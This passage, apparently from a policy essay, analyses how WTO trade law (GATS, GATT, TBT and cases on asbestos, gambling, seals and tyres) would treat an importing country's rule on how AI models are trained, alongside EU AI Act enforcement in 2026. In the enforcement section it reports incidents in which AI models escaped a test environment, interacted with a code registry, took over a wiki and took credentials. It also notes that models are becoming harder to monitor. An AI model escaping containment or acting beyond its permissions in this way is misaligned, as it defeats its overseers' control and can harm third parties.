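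The AI Office can demand documents and can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, the evaluators' access can include the weights, the source code, the computers that run the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also order the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

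Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may then "request" that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can also issue an interim order blocking a model from the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence, on its face, shows a breach.

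Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers cover providers wherever they are headquartered, and that refusing an information request is itself an offence.

Under the Act, a provider does not need the Commission's approval before it launches a model. It keeps records and answers any questions it receives. Under the example rule, nobody may offer the model until the developer has shown compliance. This creates more work for the developer and the regulator before launch, but leaves less to undo afterwards. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because a withdrawal order cannot retrieve downloaded copies.

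### August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the "simple request for information" was more complicated than its name suggests, and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55.

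On 1 September the Commission confirmed the requests without naming the recipients. The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). This fits the AI Office's stated preference for "technical compliance dialogues" before using formal powers (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

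Ten days later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier took a harder tone, telling reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

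By October the questions included containment, which the example rule does not mention. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but Constantin, relaying a report by Euronews, writes that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records that the panel of independent experts held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents that day.

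In November the Commission asked the two companies for further details on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed, according to a news report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Incident reporting has had a poor start. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had not submitted a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a code registry. OpenAI did report a later case in which its agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web points out that nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear which of the Code's deadlines would apply. A rule that counts only damage will miss near misses, which give warning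 before harm occurs.

By early December the Commission had not announced a fine, a restriction or a recall. In an open letter that Uuk also summarises, three civil-society groups urge EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to removing models from the market. They also warn that the strictest duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, a weakness whose seriousness depends on the EU's capacity to check. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and writing to 30 companies before punishing any of them is normal practice. Still, a government that wants a precedent can cite the EU only for imposing duties on foreign training, not yet for excluding a model whose developer failed to meet them.

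### China's conditions on training data

China regulated how chatbots are made before the EU did. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which have been in force since 15 August 2023. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or internal use that the public cannot access.

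Article 7 of the Measures requires providers to use training data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it. They must also work to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse. If inspectors ask, a provider has to explain where its training data came from, how much there was, and how its staff labelled it.

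Under GB/T 45654-2025, a Chinese national standard in force since 1 November 2025, developers should sample each source before collecting from it and reject it if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it sets out what a security assessment should examine.

"Harmful" has a political meaning here, because the Measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". A source full of criticism of the Communist Party would fail the sampling test. Screening sources for such content is product-related, like other data filtering. The requirement that sources be lawful is not, since a model trained on a licensed archive may be indistinguishable from one trained on a stolen copy.

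Unlike the EU, China screens some AI services before they can enter its market. A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment, and its provider must file details of its algorithm with the authorities. If a service provided from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration have other bodies take technical measures against it, which in practice can mean blocking it.

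The Measures show that the government of a large market can require an account of training before a service opens to the public. Their purpose differs from that of the example rule, since they don't cover whether a developer guarded its weights or contained its tests. They also show how broadly a government can define "safety". An exporter that accepts in principle that the EU can impose requirements on training will find it harder to object when China does so.

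### Excluding models by country of origin

Several American measures look similar but depend on where AI comes from or who made it, rather than on how it was trained. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology developed or produced in China. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced that June, is narrower. It would generally keep federal agencies from using AI made by companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but would not restrict private customers.

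A US Commerce Department rule of January 2025 already excludes some products based on origin. It bars the sale of new connected cars containing certain software from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction, beginning with the 2027 model year. The rule covers software for automated driving, so it reaches AI inside a physical product. The department was concerned that a hostile government could use such companies to collect data or interfere with the cars.

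Some of these concerns are serious, and better training practices would not remove them. A Chinese developer might test its model thoroughly and guard its weights well, and still have to obey an order from Beijing. But an origin rule is a poor way to make training safer. Because it excludes Chinese developers and admits American ones regardless of how carefully they train their models, it gives neither group a reason to change its practices.

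The example rule would admit a Chinese model whose developer met the three requirements and refuse an American model whose developer did not. A government that could not accept that result wants a rule based on a model's origin, and calling it a safety rule would invite accusations of disguised discrimination.

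## Which trade agreement applies to an AI model

A government that wants to challenge the example rule must name the treaty obligation that the rule breaches. Whether that obligation comes from GATT, GATS or the TBT Agreement depends mainly on how the model reaches the customer.

### Remote use, devices and downloads

When a customer in Lyon sends questions to a model running in Oregon, the developer is supplying a service across a border, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies. Lawyers disagree less about this case than about other ways of delivering a model. It is known in GATS as "cross-border supply" and is one of four ways to trade a service. In the other three, the customer travels abroad, the company opens a local branch, or its staff travel to the customer.

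A model installed in a phone or a car enters the country as part of a physical good, so GATT applies to it and the TBT Agreement may apply too. Chen (2025), in *生成式人工智能对跨境数字贸易国际法规制的挑战与中国因应*, defends treating installed and online models differently, arguing that the law should follow the commercial substance of a deal. The buyer of a self-driving car is mainly paying for a car that works, while the subscriber to an online model is paying for computing and information.

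The division has odd results. Krummenacher's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence* points out that software bought online enters tariff-free, while the same software installed on an imported computer can raise the duty, because customs officers charge it on the computer's full value. Many devices also combine the two routes. A phone may run a small model itself and send harder requests to a much larger one abroad. Usually only the larger model would exceed the example rule's threshold, so the rule would restrict a service even though the customer had bought a phone.

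Downloaded weights are the disputed case. Customs officers would treat a disk of weights sent by post as a good, and a customer who downloads the file also gets a copy to keep and run without the developer's help. But a download has no physical form and never passes through customs. In a 2009 dispute over music, the Appellate Body read China's promise to open up the distribution of sound recordings as including distribution over the internet, which supports treating downloads as services. WTO members began a work programme on electronic commerce in 1998, and Krummenacher found that they were still negotiating over the distinction between goods and services 25 years later. Chen doubts that adding "AI services" to GATS would help, because the new category would also include goods.

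The dispute matters because GATT's main duties cover all goods, whereas much of GATS binds a country only where it has made commitments. If the importer committed to little on computer services, the exporter will argue that weights are goods. Open-weight models give it another reason to do so, because a local company may download the weights and sell access to the model. The service supplier is then a local firm, but if the weights are goods, the developer's government can still complain that the rule restricts their use. WTO judges have held that one measure can fall under both agreements, so a careful drafter would prepare for both.

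### How to read a country's services commitments

Some GATS duties apply to almost every service. Article II, for example, requires equal treatment among foreign suppliers, apart from exemptions that members listed in advance. Two others apply only where a member has accepted them. These are market access, under Article XVI, and national treatment, under Article XVII, which means treating foreign suppliers no less favourably than domestic ones. Each member records its promises in a schedule. Two entries from an invented schedule might look like this:

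| Sector | How the service arrives | Limits on market access | Limits on national treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Across the border | None | None |
| Data processing | Through a local branch or company | Foreign ownership of at most 50 per cent | None |
| Film and video production | Across the border | Unbound | Unbound |

"None" is the most generous entry and means that the country keeps no limits. "Unbound" means that the country promises nothing, and it also promises nothing for sectors its schedule leaves out. The reader also has to check the "horizontal" section at the start, where a country can reserve limits that apply to every sector it lists.

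Nearly all members based their schedules on a WTO list of 12 sectors and more than 150 subsectors, which has no entry for AI. Chen tries to place several AI products in the underlying classification, putting a text generator under computer services, a code generator under programming, an image generator under film and video production, and a tool for managing supply chains under management consulting. A general-purpose model can do all of this work, so the country with the invented schedule might admit that it had opened its market to text generation but deny that it had promised anything on images.

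The exporter would reply that customers buy only access to a program that processes whatever they send it, and that this is a computer service. That seems the better reading for a general-purpose model. It would help exporters a lot, because the EU and the United States are among the WTO members with broad commitments on computer services. However, WTO judges have not yet classified an AI model.

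A full market-access commitment rules out six listed kinds of limit, most of them numerical, such as a cap on the number of suppliers. In a case about online gambling, the Appellate Body treated an American ban on remote supply as a quota of zero. The example rule sets no quota, and any developer that meets its conditions can supply customers remotely, so it looks more like a quality standard.

Article VI of GATS also limits standards. A country that has made a commitment may not undermine it with a standard that nobody could reasonably have expected when it made the commitment and that is more burdensome than necessary "to ensure the quality of the service". Nobody in the 1990s expected rules on protecting model weights, and protecting them does not improve a model's answers, so an exporter could make a respectable case against such rules.

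### Asbestos and "like" products

The rules against discrimination apply to "like" things, and the leading case on likeness in goods concerns asbestos. From 1997, France banned asbestos and products containing it, with narrow exceptions, but still allowed substitute fibres made of cellulose, glass or PVA, a plastic. Canada, a major exporter of asbestos, argued at the WTO that asbestos and the substitutes were like products and that France was treating Canadian asbestos less favourably. The panel agreed but excused the ban on health grounds. In 2001 the Appellate Body reversed the finding that the products were like.

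The Appellate Body held that likeness under Article III is fundamentally about competition. Judges usually sort the evidence under four criteria: the products' physical properties, their end-uses, consumers' tastes and habits, and their tariff classification. These criteria are aids to organising the evidence, and judges must also weigh relevant evidence that fits none of them.

The panel had refused to consider the health risk because it thought doing so would leave the health exception with little purpose, but the Appellate Body disagreed. Asbestos fibres cause cancer because of their structure and chemistry, so their toxicity is a physical property, and the substitutes do not share it to the same extent. The risk also affects buyers' choices. The immediate buyers were manufacturers, who had to consider what their customers would accept, whether those customers might sue, and the cost of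 handling asbestos safely.

When two products are physically very different, the complaining country has a heavy burden of proving that they still compete. Canada lost because it had called consumers' tastes irrelevant and submitted no evidence about them. It lost even on cement products that differed mainly in the type of fibre and had the same tariff classification.

One of the three judges wanted to rule that asbestos and its substitutes were not "like" products, regardless of the market evidence. This judge also doubted that likeness should be a "fundamentally" economic question. The other two would not go that far. Under their approach, a danger counts at this stage only if it shows in the product's properties or buyers' behaviour.

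The Appellate Body also upheld the ban under the health exception. It accepted France's aim of halting asbestos-related disease and did not require a numerical estimate of the risk. Canada's alternative, rules for handling asbestos safely, would have left a significant risk, particularly for builders and people repairing their own homes. The Appellate Body added that a government need not follow majority scientific opinion and may rely in good faith on a divergent view from "qualified and respected" sources.

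This last point helps an importer worried about AI, because researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. But the danger of asbestos was widely accepted. International bodies had recognised it as a carcinogen since 1977, and all four experts the panel consulted agreed that it was dangerous. An importer could cite the ruling for its right to side with a minority of serious researchers, but it would still need research that supports its position.

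The ruling helps exporters more on likeness. Suppose two phones contain models with identical weights, but only one model's developer met the example rule's requirements. The phones have the same properties, uses and tariff classification, so only consumers' tastes could distinguish them. A bank might refuse a model whose weights had been stolen, because the thief could study it for weaknesses. But a few such refusals would not prove that the phones do not compete, so a panel would probably find them to be like products.

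That alone would not make the rule unlawful. A country may distinguish between like products as long as it does not treat the imported group less favourably than the domestic group. Suppose four domestic models and ten foreign ones exceed the threshold. The exporter has a weak case if the rule excludes two of the four and five of the ten, but a strong one if it excludes none of the four and eight of the ten.

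### Suppliers from uncooperative countries

GATT refers to like products but not to "like producers", whereas GATS covers "like services and service suppliers". The inclusion of suppliers could matter a great deal for a rule about how developers behave.

In the main case, Panama challenged eight measures that Argentina had imposed, mostly on suppliers from countries that did not share tax information with it. Four were tax measures, and the rest covered reinsurance, capital markets, foreign exchange and the registration of foreign companies' branches, according to the law firm White & Case. The panel noted that a supplier's treatment depended on whether its home country was on Argentina's list of cooperative countries, and concluded that suppliers from listed and unlisted countries were like "by reason of origin".

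In 2016 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the panel should not have excused Panama from proving likeness. A complaining country can skip that proof only if the measure distinguishes exclusively by origin, and the panel itself had doubted that Argentina's did. The panel should also have assessed Argentina's evidence that access to tax information affected consumers' preferences. The Appellate Body confirmed that judges must consider both the service and its supplier, with weights that depend on the case. It did not decide whether the Argentine and Panamanian services were in fact like.

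The Appellate Body corrected the panel on another point, this time in Panama's favour. The panel had accepted Argentina's regulatory reasons as an excuse for treatment that put Panamanian suppliers at a disadvantage. The Appellate Body held that, under GATS, treatment is less favourable if it shifts the conditions of competition against foreign suppliers, and that a government's reasons for doing so should be considered under the exceptions.

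The article *National Tax Regulation, Voluntary International Standards, and the GATS* argues that the Appellate Body reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons, and missed a chance to clarify how far members may go to enforce their own regulations. The criticism is fair, because some customers choose a bank in a secretive country for its secrecy, which is what the tax authority objects to. Careless AI development raises the same problem. The people at risk from stolen weights are mostly not the developer's customers, so the customers' choices are weak evidence of the danger.

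Even so, the ruling gives an importer an argument under GATS that GATT does not offer. Protecting weights and supervising staff leave no trace in a model, but they are characteristics of the supplier. If the importer can show that customers choose suppliers partly for these precautions, for example that hospitals and banks require security audits before they buy, it can argue that developers who take them are not "like" suppliers to those who don't. The example rule also judges each developer separately, so an exporter could not presume likeness, as it might if the importer admitted or excluded whole countries.

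### Methods that leave no trace and the TBT Agreement

The TBT Agreement excludes services, so it can apply to a model in a device and perhaps to downloaded weights, but not to a model used remotely. It defines a technical regulation as a mandatory document that lays down "product characteristics or their related processes and production methods". An outright ban can qualify. In the asbestos case, the WTO's Appellate Body looked at the French decree as a whole and found it to be a technical regulation.

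Lawyers disagree about the words "their related". On a narrow reading, a method counts only if it affects the product's characteristics, so filtering the training data would count but guarding the weights would not. On a wide reading, a method counts if the producer used it to make the product. The narrow reading fits the text better, since "their" refers back to the characteristics. In its 2014 ruling on seal products, the Appellate Body asked for a "sufficient nexus" between the method and the product's characteristics, but did not decide whether the seal rules had one.

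*Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo 2024) lists whether AI fits the TBT framework as an unresolved problem, although several countries have already notified AI measures to the TBT Committee. These notifications show caution more than agreement about the law, because a government loses little by notifying unnecessarily.

The exporting country may well be the one arguing that the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applies, because the agreement adds to the importing country's duties. A technical regulation must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective. The importing country must normally base the regulation on relevant international standards where they exist, and let other members comment on a draft that departs from those standards and may significantly affect trade.

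The agreement has no list of general exceptions like GATT's, so the Appellate Body considers the importer's reasons when it tests for discrimination. According to the WTO report on Argentina, judges first ask whether a regulation puts imports at a competitive disadvantage. If it does, they ask whether the disadvantage "stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction".

### Calibrating a rule to risk

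Labels are easier to bring under the TBT Agreement. Its definition also mentions labelling requirements for a production method, but without the word "related". The agreement therefore covered the American "dolphin-safe" label, which Mexico challenged in US – Tuna II, even though a dolphin's death leaves no trace in the tuna.

The label's conditions were strict for large boats in the eastern tropical Pacific, where the Mexican fleet fished. The captain and an independent observer had to certify that the crew had not set nets on dolphins and that no dolphin had been killed or seriously injured. In most other waters the conditions ruled out only deliberate netting of dolphins, so tuna could carry the label even if other fishing methods had killed dolphins. In 2012 the Appellate Body found that the United States had not "calibrated" these conditions to the risks that different fishing methods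 posed to dolphins in different seas. The United States kept the strict conditions for Mexico's fishery and tightened the others, and the Appellate Body accepted the revised rules in 2018.

The example rule's fixed cut-off has a similar weakness. If the importer's own developers sold equally capable models trained with slightly less computing than the cut-off, a foreign developer could complain that the rule exempted models posing an equal risk. The importer might then have to extend the rule to its own companies. The importer could also vary the requirements, demanding stronger protection for the weights of a model that can break into networks than for one that cannot.

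### Palm oil and distant deforestation

The EU has targets for renewable energy, but it limits how much fuel made from food crops can count towards them. The limits are tightest for crops with a high risk of indirect land-use change, which happens when a fuel crop takes over farmland and somebody clears a forest elsewhere to grow the displaced food. The fuel can then cause more emissions than it saves (European Commission, 2024). The EU put palm oil in the high-risk class, and Malaysia and Indonesia complained.

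This harm is even less closely connected to the product than pickers' wages are to strawberries, because the cleared forest may belong to someone who has never dealt with the palm-oil grower. Yet in the Malaysian case of 2024, a WTO panel found that the EU's limits were technical regulations and did not find their basic design unlawful under the TBT Agreement. Malaysia failed to show that the limits restricted trade more than necessary.

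The EU lost because of how it ran the scheme. It had not reviewed its data on land use in time, and its procedure for certifying particular batches as low-risk was deficient. It had also failed to notify other members of its plans and invite comments. Under GATT, the panel found that the high-risk limits treated Malaysian fuel less favourably than like products from the EU. The limits served purposes that the general exceptions allow, but the EU could not rely on those exceptions because of the late review and the poor certification procedure. One panellist thought the limits themselves were a disguised restriction on trade.

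The same panel heard Indonesia's case. According to Argus Media, its 2025 report again accepted the limits in principle and faulted the late review and the low-risk criteria. In February 2025, the EU told the WTO that the panel had confirmed the EU's legal framework was compatible with WTO law, "provided certain changes are made" (EEAS's *EU STATEMENTS AT THE REGULAR DISPUTE SETTLEMENT BODY MEETING, 24 FEBRUARY 2025* (2025)). That description is generous because the EU lost part of the case, though its basic policy survived.

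These rulings do not settle whether the TBT Agreement covers rules on securing model weights. The EU sorted fuels by the crop they came from, and a fuel's raw material is closer to a product characteristic than a developer's security measures are. The rulings show that products can be "like" despite having very different effects on the environment, and that a country can lose a case by failing to review a defensible rule. An importer would make the same mistake as the EU if it never reviewed the threshold of 10^25 operations.

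### Studies of the AI Act

Legal scholars have begun to test the EU's AI Act against these agreements, but they have mostly examined a different part of the Act. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, finds potential for conflict with both agreements, but analyses only the Act's outright prohibitions, such as those on AI systems that manipulate vulnerable groups or score people's social behaviour. Fang also examines prohibited AI in a later study, *欧盟《人工智能法案》在GATS规则下的合法性*.

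Soprana's conclusion does not automatically apply to rules on training. A ban on social scoring depends on what a system does, so it is easier to describe as a rule about product characteristics. It also closes the market to every supplier of such systems, which exposes it to the argument that it amounts to a quota of zero. The example rule is less exposed to that argument but harder to connect to the product.

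Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, doubts that WTO rules suit AI at all and recommends that countries deal with it in bilateral and regional trade agreements. Such agreements could settle how model weights are classified between the countries that sign them. If a developer's home government had not signed, it could still bring a WTO case.

### Where the example rule would probably breach

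When a model is used remotely, the importer's legal risk depends on its GATS schedule of commitments. If it has made a full commitment on data processing, it faces claims under both national treatment and Article VI. Even without a commitment, it must treat suppliers from different foreign countries equally. A country with no large developers of its own faces little risk from a national-treatment claim, because the rule favours no domestic group. But if most American developers qualified and most Chinese developers did not, China could argue that the rule gave American services an advantage over like Chinese ones. Under GATS, the importer could not defend the rule at that stage by giving good reasons for it, so it would have to rely on an exception.

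If a panel classed downloaded weights as goods, the exporter would not need a commitment in the importer's schedule. It could bring the same complaints about unequal treatment under Articles I and III of GATT, and it would have the stronger argument on likeness because a producer's conduct counts for less under GATT. An importer that relied on a narrow services schedule could therefore win a dispute over remote use and still lose one over downloaded weights.

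For a model inside a device, the exporter might also argue that stopping a phone at the border is an import ban under Article XI, as the 1991 tuna panel would have found. Such a ban would be a breach even if the rule treated everyone equally. The importer has a reasonable answer, since the asbestos panel assessed France's import ban under Article III together with the domestic ban it helped to enforce. The claim about unequal treatment would remain. The TBT Agreement might also apply, most plausibly to requirement (a), the only one of the three likely to lead to different weights.

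An importer could avoid much of this by regulating the model's abilities instead. A model that gives real help in making a nerve agent differs from one that does not, much as asbestos differs from glass fibre, and the importer could argue that the two are not like products. The importer cannot make that argument under GATT for requirements (b) and (c). If they exclude one country's developers much more often than another's, the importer will probably need an exception to keep them.

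## Public-interest grounds for excluding a model

An importing government that relies on an exception must show that its rule serves a purpose on the treaty's list, and serves it closely enough. It must also apply the rule fairly, as the opening clause requires. The governments that banned retreaded tyres, online gambling and seal products all justified their aims but lost because they did not meet the fairness requirement.

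Shang and Du, in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, expect that trade sanctions on AI products would probably breach GATT's basic duties, and those of GATS where the importing country has made commitments. The outcome of a dispute would therefore depend on whether an exception applies.

### Why AI is harder to defend than shrimp

The United States could defend its shrimp ban under the exception for exhaustible natural resources because WTO judges count sea turtles as such a resource. A measure under this exception only has to "relate to" conservation, while a measure under the exceptions for life and health or for public morals has to be "necessary". Public Citizen calculated that governments failed the "relating to" test in 37.5 per cent of cases and the necessity test in 61 per cent. These percentages are rough because there have been few cases.

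The example rule does not conserve a natural resource. A WTO panel once accepted clean air as one, but a hospital's computer network is very different from clean air. A rule limiting the water and electricity used in training might qualify, but it would have a different purpose. The conservation exception would also cover only goods, since GATS has no equivalent.

| Ground | In GATT (goods) | In GATS (services) | Required link between rule and aim |
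|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation of exhaustible natural resources | Yes | No | "Relating to" |
| Human, animal or plant life or health | Yes | Yes | "Necessary" |
| Public morals | Yes | Yes | "Necessary" |
| Public order | No | Yes | "Necessary", against a serious threat to a fundamental interest |
| Essential security | Yes | Yes | What the country "considers necessary", in listed circumstances |

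Protecting life and health is the obvious ground for a rule meant to stop models from helping to make nerve agents. It fits the incidents of 2026 less well, because the models took credentials and database records but are not known to have injured anyone. An importing country that relied only on this ground would have to base its case mostly on harms that have not happened yet.

The public order exception in GATS covers computer break-ins better. The panel in the gambling case defined public order as the preservation of a society's fundamental interests, as reflected in its law and policy. A footnote in GATS also requires a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to one of those interests. Working payment systems and hospitals are surely fundamental interests, though one stolen database might not be a serious enough threat to them. GATT has no public order exception, so an importing country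 that blocks a phone because of the model inside it would have to rely on the exceptions for life and health or public morals.

GATS also has an exception for measures necessary to enforce other laws, including safety laws. An importer could argue that the example rule helps enforce its law against computer intrusion. The law being enforced must itself comply with GATS, so the importer could not cite the example rule as that law.

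### What "necessary" means

The usual test comes from a dispute over Korea's rules for selling beef. A 1990 law made small shops choose between domestic and imported beef, while supermarkets could sell both in separate areas. The vast majority of small shops chose domestic beef, according to Quimbee's *Korea—Measures Affecting Imports of Fresh, Chilled, and Frozen Beef*. Korea argued that the separation stopped traders from passing off cheap foreign beef as Korean and was necessary to enforce its law against deceptive practices.

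The Appellate Body rejected this defence in 2000. It held that a necessary measure need not be indispensable, but must be much closer to indispensable than to merely making a contribution. Korea dealt with the same kind of fraud in other products through ordinary policing, and the Appellate Body took this as a sign that policing could work for beef too.

Later panels have followed the same order. They assess the importance of the interest at stake, then how much the measure contributes to it and how much trade it restricts. If the measure still looks necessary, they compare it with less restrictive alternatives. An alternative counts only if it would achieve the importing country's chosen level of protection and the country could adopt it without prohibitive cost or serious technical difficulty.

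The importer has to present evidence that its measure is necessary, but it does not have to rule out every possible alternative. The exporter must propose an alternative, and the importer must then explain why it would not work.

The Appellate Body calls this process "weighing and balancing". Regan (2007) argues that it had never balanced anything. In every case, he writes, it also stated that members choose their own level of protection, and that principle decided the outcome. If he is right, a panel would ask whether a less trade-restrictive AI rule could provide the same safety, not whether the safety gained justifies the trade lost. In December 2007, however, the Appellate Body added a condition that limits what an importing member can choose.

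### Waste tyres and qualitative evidence

Discarded tyres collect rainwater, where mosquitoes that spread dengue can breed, and piles of them can catch fire and release toxic smoke. Retreaded tyres, which are worn tyres with a new outer layer, wear out sooner than new ones, so Brazil banned imports of them. The European Communities, which exported retreaded tyres, complained.

The Appellate Body accepted a step-by-step argument that the ban would reduce the number of waste tyres, although Brazil could not say by how much. Without the imports, drivers would buy either new tyres, which last longer, or Brazilian retreads, which reuse tyres already in the country. The panel had checked the assumptions, including whether Brazilian tyres were good enough to retread and whether local firms had the capacity to do it. According to the WTO report, numerical estimates would have been "very useful",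 but their absence did not defeat the argument.

Because an import ban restricts trade so severely, the Appellate Body required it to be capable of making a "material contribution" to its aim. It rejected Brazil's argument that even a marginal contribution was enough because Brazil wanted to reduce the risk as far as possible. However, it recognised that some problems need several measures working together, and that the results of some measures, such as those against climate change, may take years to appear. In such cases, a government can show this contribution through projections, or through qualitative reasoning from tested hypotheses supported by sufficient evidence.

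In the later seal case, the Appellate Body declined to require every measure to make a material contribution to its objective. Judges consider the size of the contribution together with the other factors.

The European Communities proposed several alternatives, including collection schemes, landfill, incineration and recycling. Brazil already had a collection scheme, which the judges treated as a complement to the ban. The other methods carried their own risks or could not dispose of enough tyres at a reasonable cost. An AI exporter might likewise propose that the importing country test finished models. If the country already does so, and its rule on training addresses what those tests miss, the proposal is not a real alternative.

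Brazil still lost the case because its ban exempted retreaded tyres from other members of MERCOSUR, the South American trade bloc, and because its courts had let local firms import used tyres despite a separate ban on those.

### The American ban on online gambling

The closest precedent for a remotely supplied AI model is a 2003 complaint by Antigua and Barbuda, which had an online betting industry. The complaint challenged the Wire Act, the Travel Act and the Illegal Gambling Business Act, three American federal laws that together prohibited remote gambling. WTO judges found that the United States had opened this market in its GATS schedule, so the ban was a breach unless an exception applied.

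The United States defended its ban on remote betting on grounds of public morals and public order. It argued that remote betting worsened money laundering, fraud, compulsive gambling and gambling by children, because bets are fast and almost anonymous, people can place them alone at home, and betting sites cost little to set up. The panel accepted the evidence on all four problems, but not on organised crime, for which the United States had offered nothing concrete. It also accepted that the interests were "vital and important in the highest degree", but found the ban unnecessary because the United States had turned down Antigua's invitation to negotiate.

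The Appellate Body reversed that finding in April 2005. It reasoned that a panel cannot compare negotiations with a ban because their result is uncertain. Antigua had suggested no other alternative that the panel considered valid, so the Appellate Body found the ban necessary. A country that restricts AI imports can cite this ruling if an exporting country objects that it should have sought a treaty first, although negotiation may still matter under the opening clause.

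The United States argued that its laws were fair because they applied equally to domestic and foreign suppliers. Antigua pointed to another law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, which appeared to let American firms take bets on races by telephone or electronically. The United States replied that a civil statute could not repeal criminal laws by implication. The panel was not persuaded, and the Appellate Body upheld its conclusion. Neither found that the Act permitted such bets, but the United States had the burden of proof and had not shown that the ban covered domestic horserace betting.

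Antigua also complained that the United States had convicted an Antiguan operator while leaving similar American companies alone. The panel counted this against the United States. The Appellate Body disagreed, reasoning that five examples proved little without evidence of how many suppliers there were, whom the authorities usually prosecuted and why they had spared particular firms.

Pauwelyn (2005) reported that the United States called the ruling "an important victory", but warned that some of its findings might cause problems for the country later. The United States did not bring its law into compliance, and in 2007 an arbitrator allowed Antigua to suspend intellectual property obligations worth $21 million a year.

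The American defence failed because of a law that was not among the three Antigua had challenged. The drafter of the example rule therefore has to check other laws for exemptions. Suppose an older law on public research let a national laboratory sell access to its model without oversight from the AI regulator. A foreign developer's government could cite that law even if the example rule itself treated domestic and foreign developers alike.

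### Seal hunting and public morals

Like the example rule, and unlike the gambling laws, the EU's ban on seal products concerned how a product was made. Commercial hunters club or shoot seals on the ice or from boats, and many Europeans objected to the suffering. The EU had banned the skins of harp and hooded seal pups since 1983. A-LAW's *The trade in Seal Products and the WTO* (2023) describes how two later regulations, from 2009 and 2010, built on that ban. The regulations closed the EU market to most seal products, with exceptions for traditional hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities and for small hunts to manage marine resources.

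Canada and Norway challenged the EU's ban on seal products at the WTO. In 2014, the Appellate Body ruled that the TBT Agreement did not cover the ban, but that the ban breached GATT. The exception for indigenous hunts treated products from Greenland better than those from Canada and Norway, and the exception for marine management favoured EU products over imports.

The Appellate Body accepted, however, that the ban was necessary to protect public morals. According to Mondaq, earlier cases had dealt with animal welfare under other exceptions. Canada argued that the EU had to prove a risk to public morals, as a country has to prove a risk to health. The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that the search for a risk, which scientific methods can help with in health cases, does not suit public morals. Canada also argued that the EU tolerated similar suffering in its slaughterhouses and deer hunts,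 but the Appellate Body held that a country may set different levels of protection for similar moral concerns.

Canada and Norway proposed that the EU admit seal products from hunts certified as humane. The panel doubted that inspectors could monitor hunting well enough, and the Appellate Body agreed that certification was not a reasonably available alternative. The example rule resembles this rejected proposal because it admits any developer who can prove good practice. That makes it less restrictive than a ban, but an importer that could not check the proof would face the same difficulty the panel saw in monitoring hunts.

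The EU lost on fairness because, as Mondaq explains, it had not properly compared the suffering in indigenous and commercial hunts, and it had given Greenland's communities more guidance on qualifying for the indigenous exception than it gave indigenous communities elsewhere. It later dropped the marine-management exception and added welfare conditions to the indigenous one.

A country that imports AI could argue that its citizens think it wrong to buy a service from a company that endangered strangers while developing it. Shang and Du discuss a related argument that export controls can protect citizens from feeling that they abet another country's abuses. The importing country would need evidence that its citizens hold this view. In the gambling case, the panel relied on congressional reports and testimony, so parliamentary debates held before the country adopted the rule would help.

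Public morals are still a poor main ground for the example rule. Many people have strong feelings about the clubbing of seals, but few have a moral view on how many employees can copy a model's weights. Governments could also use this ground to defend a wide range of rules. China, for example, already requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and could defend that requirement on moral grounds. An importing country would do better to plead public order first for services and the protection of life and health first for goods, with public morals as a fallback.

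### Essential security

A government worried about hostile states or AI-assisted weapons may prefer to invoke a security exception. Article XXI of GATT allows a member to take action that "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in certain circumstances, including when the action relates to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or is taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations". GATS has a similar article.

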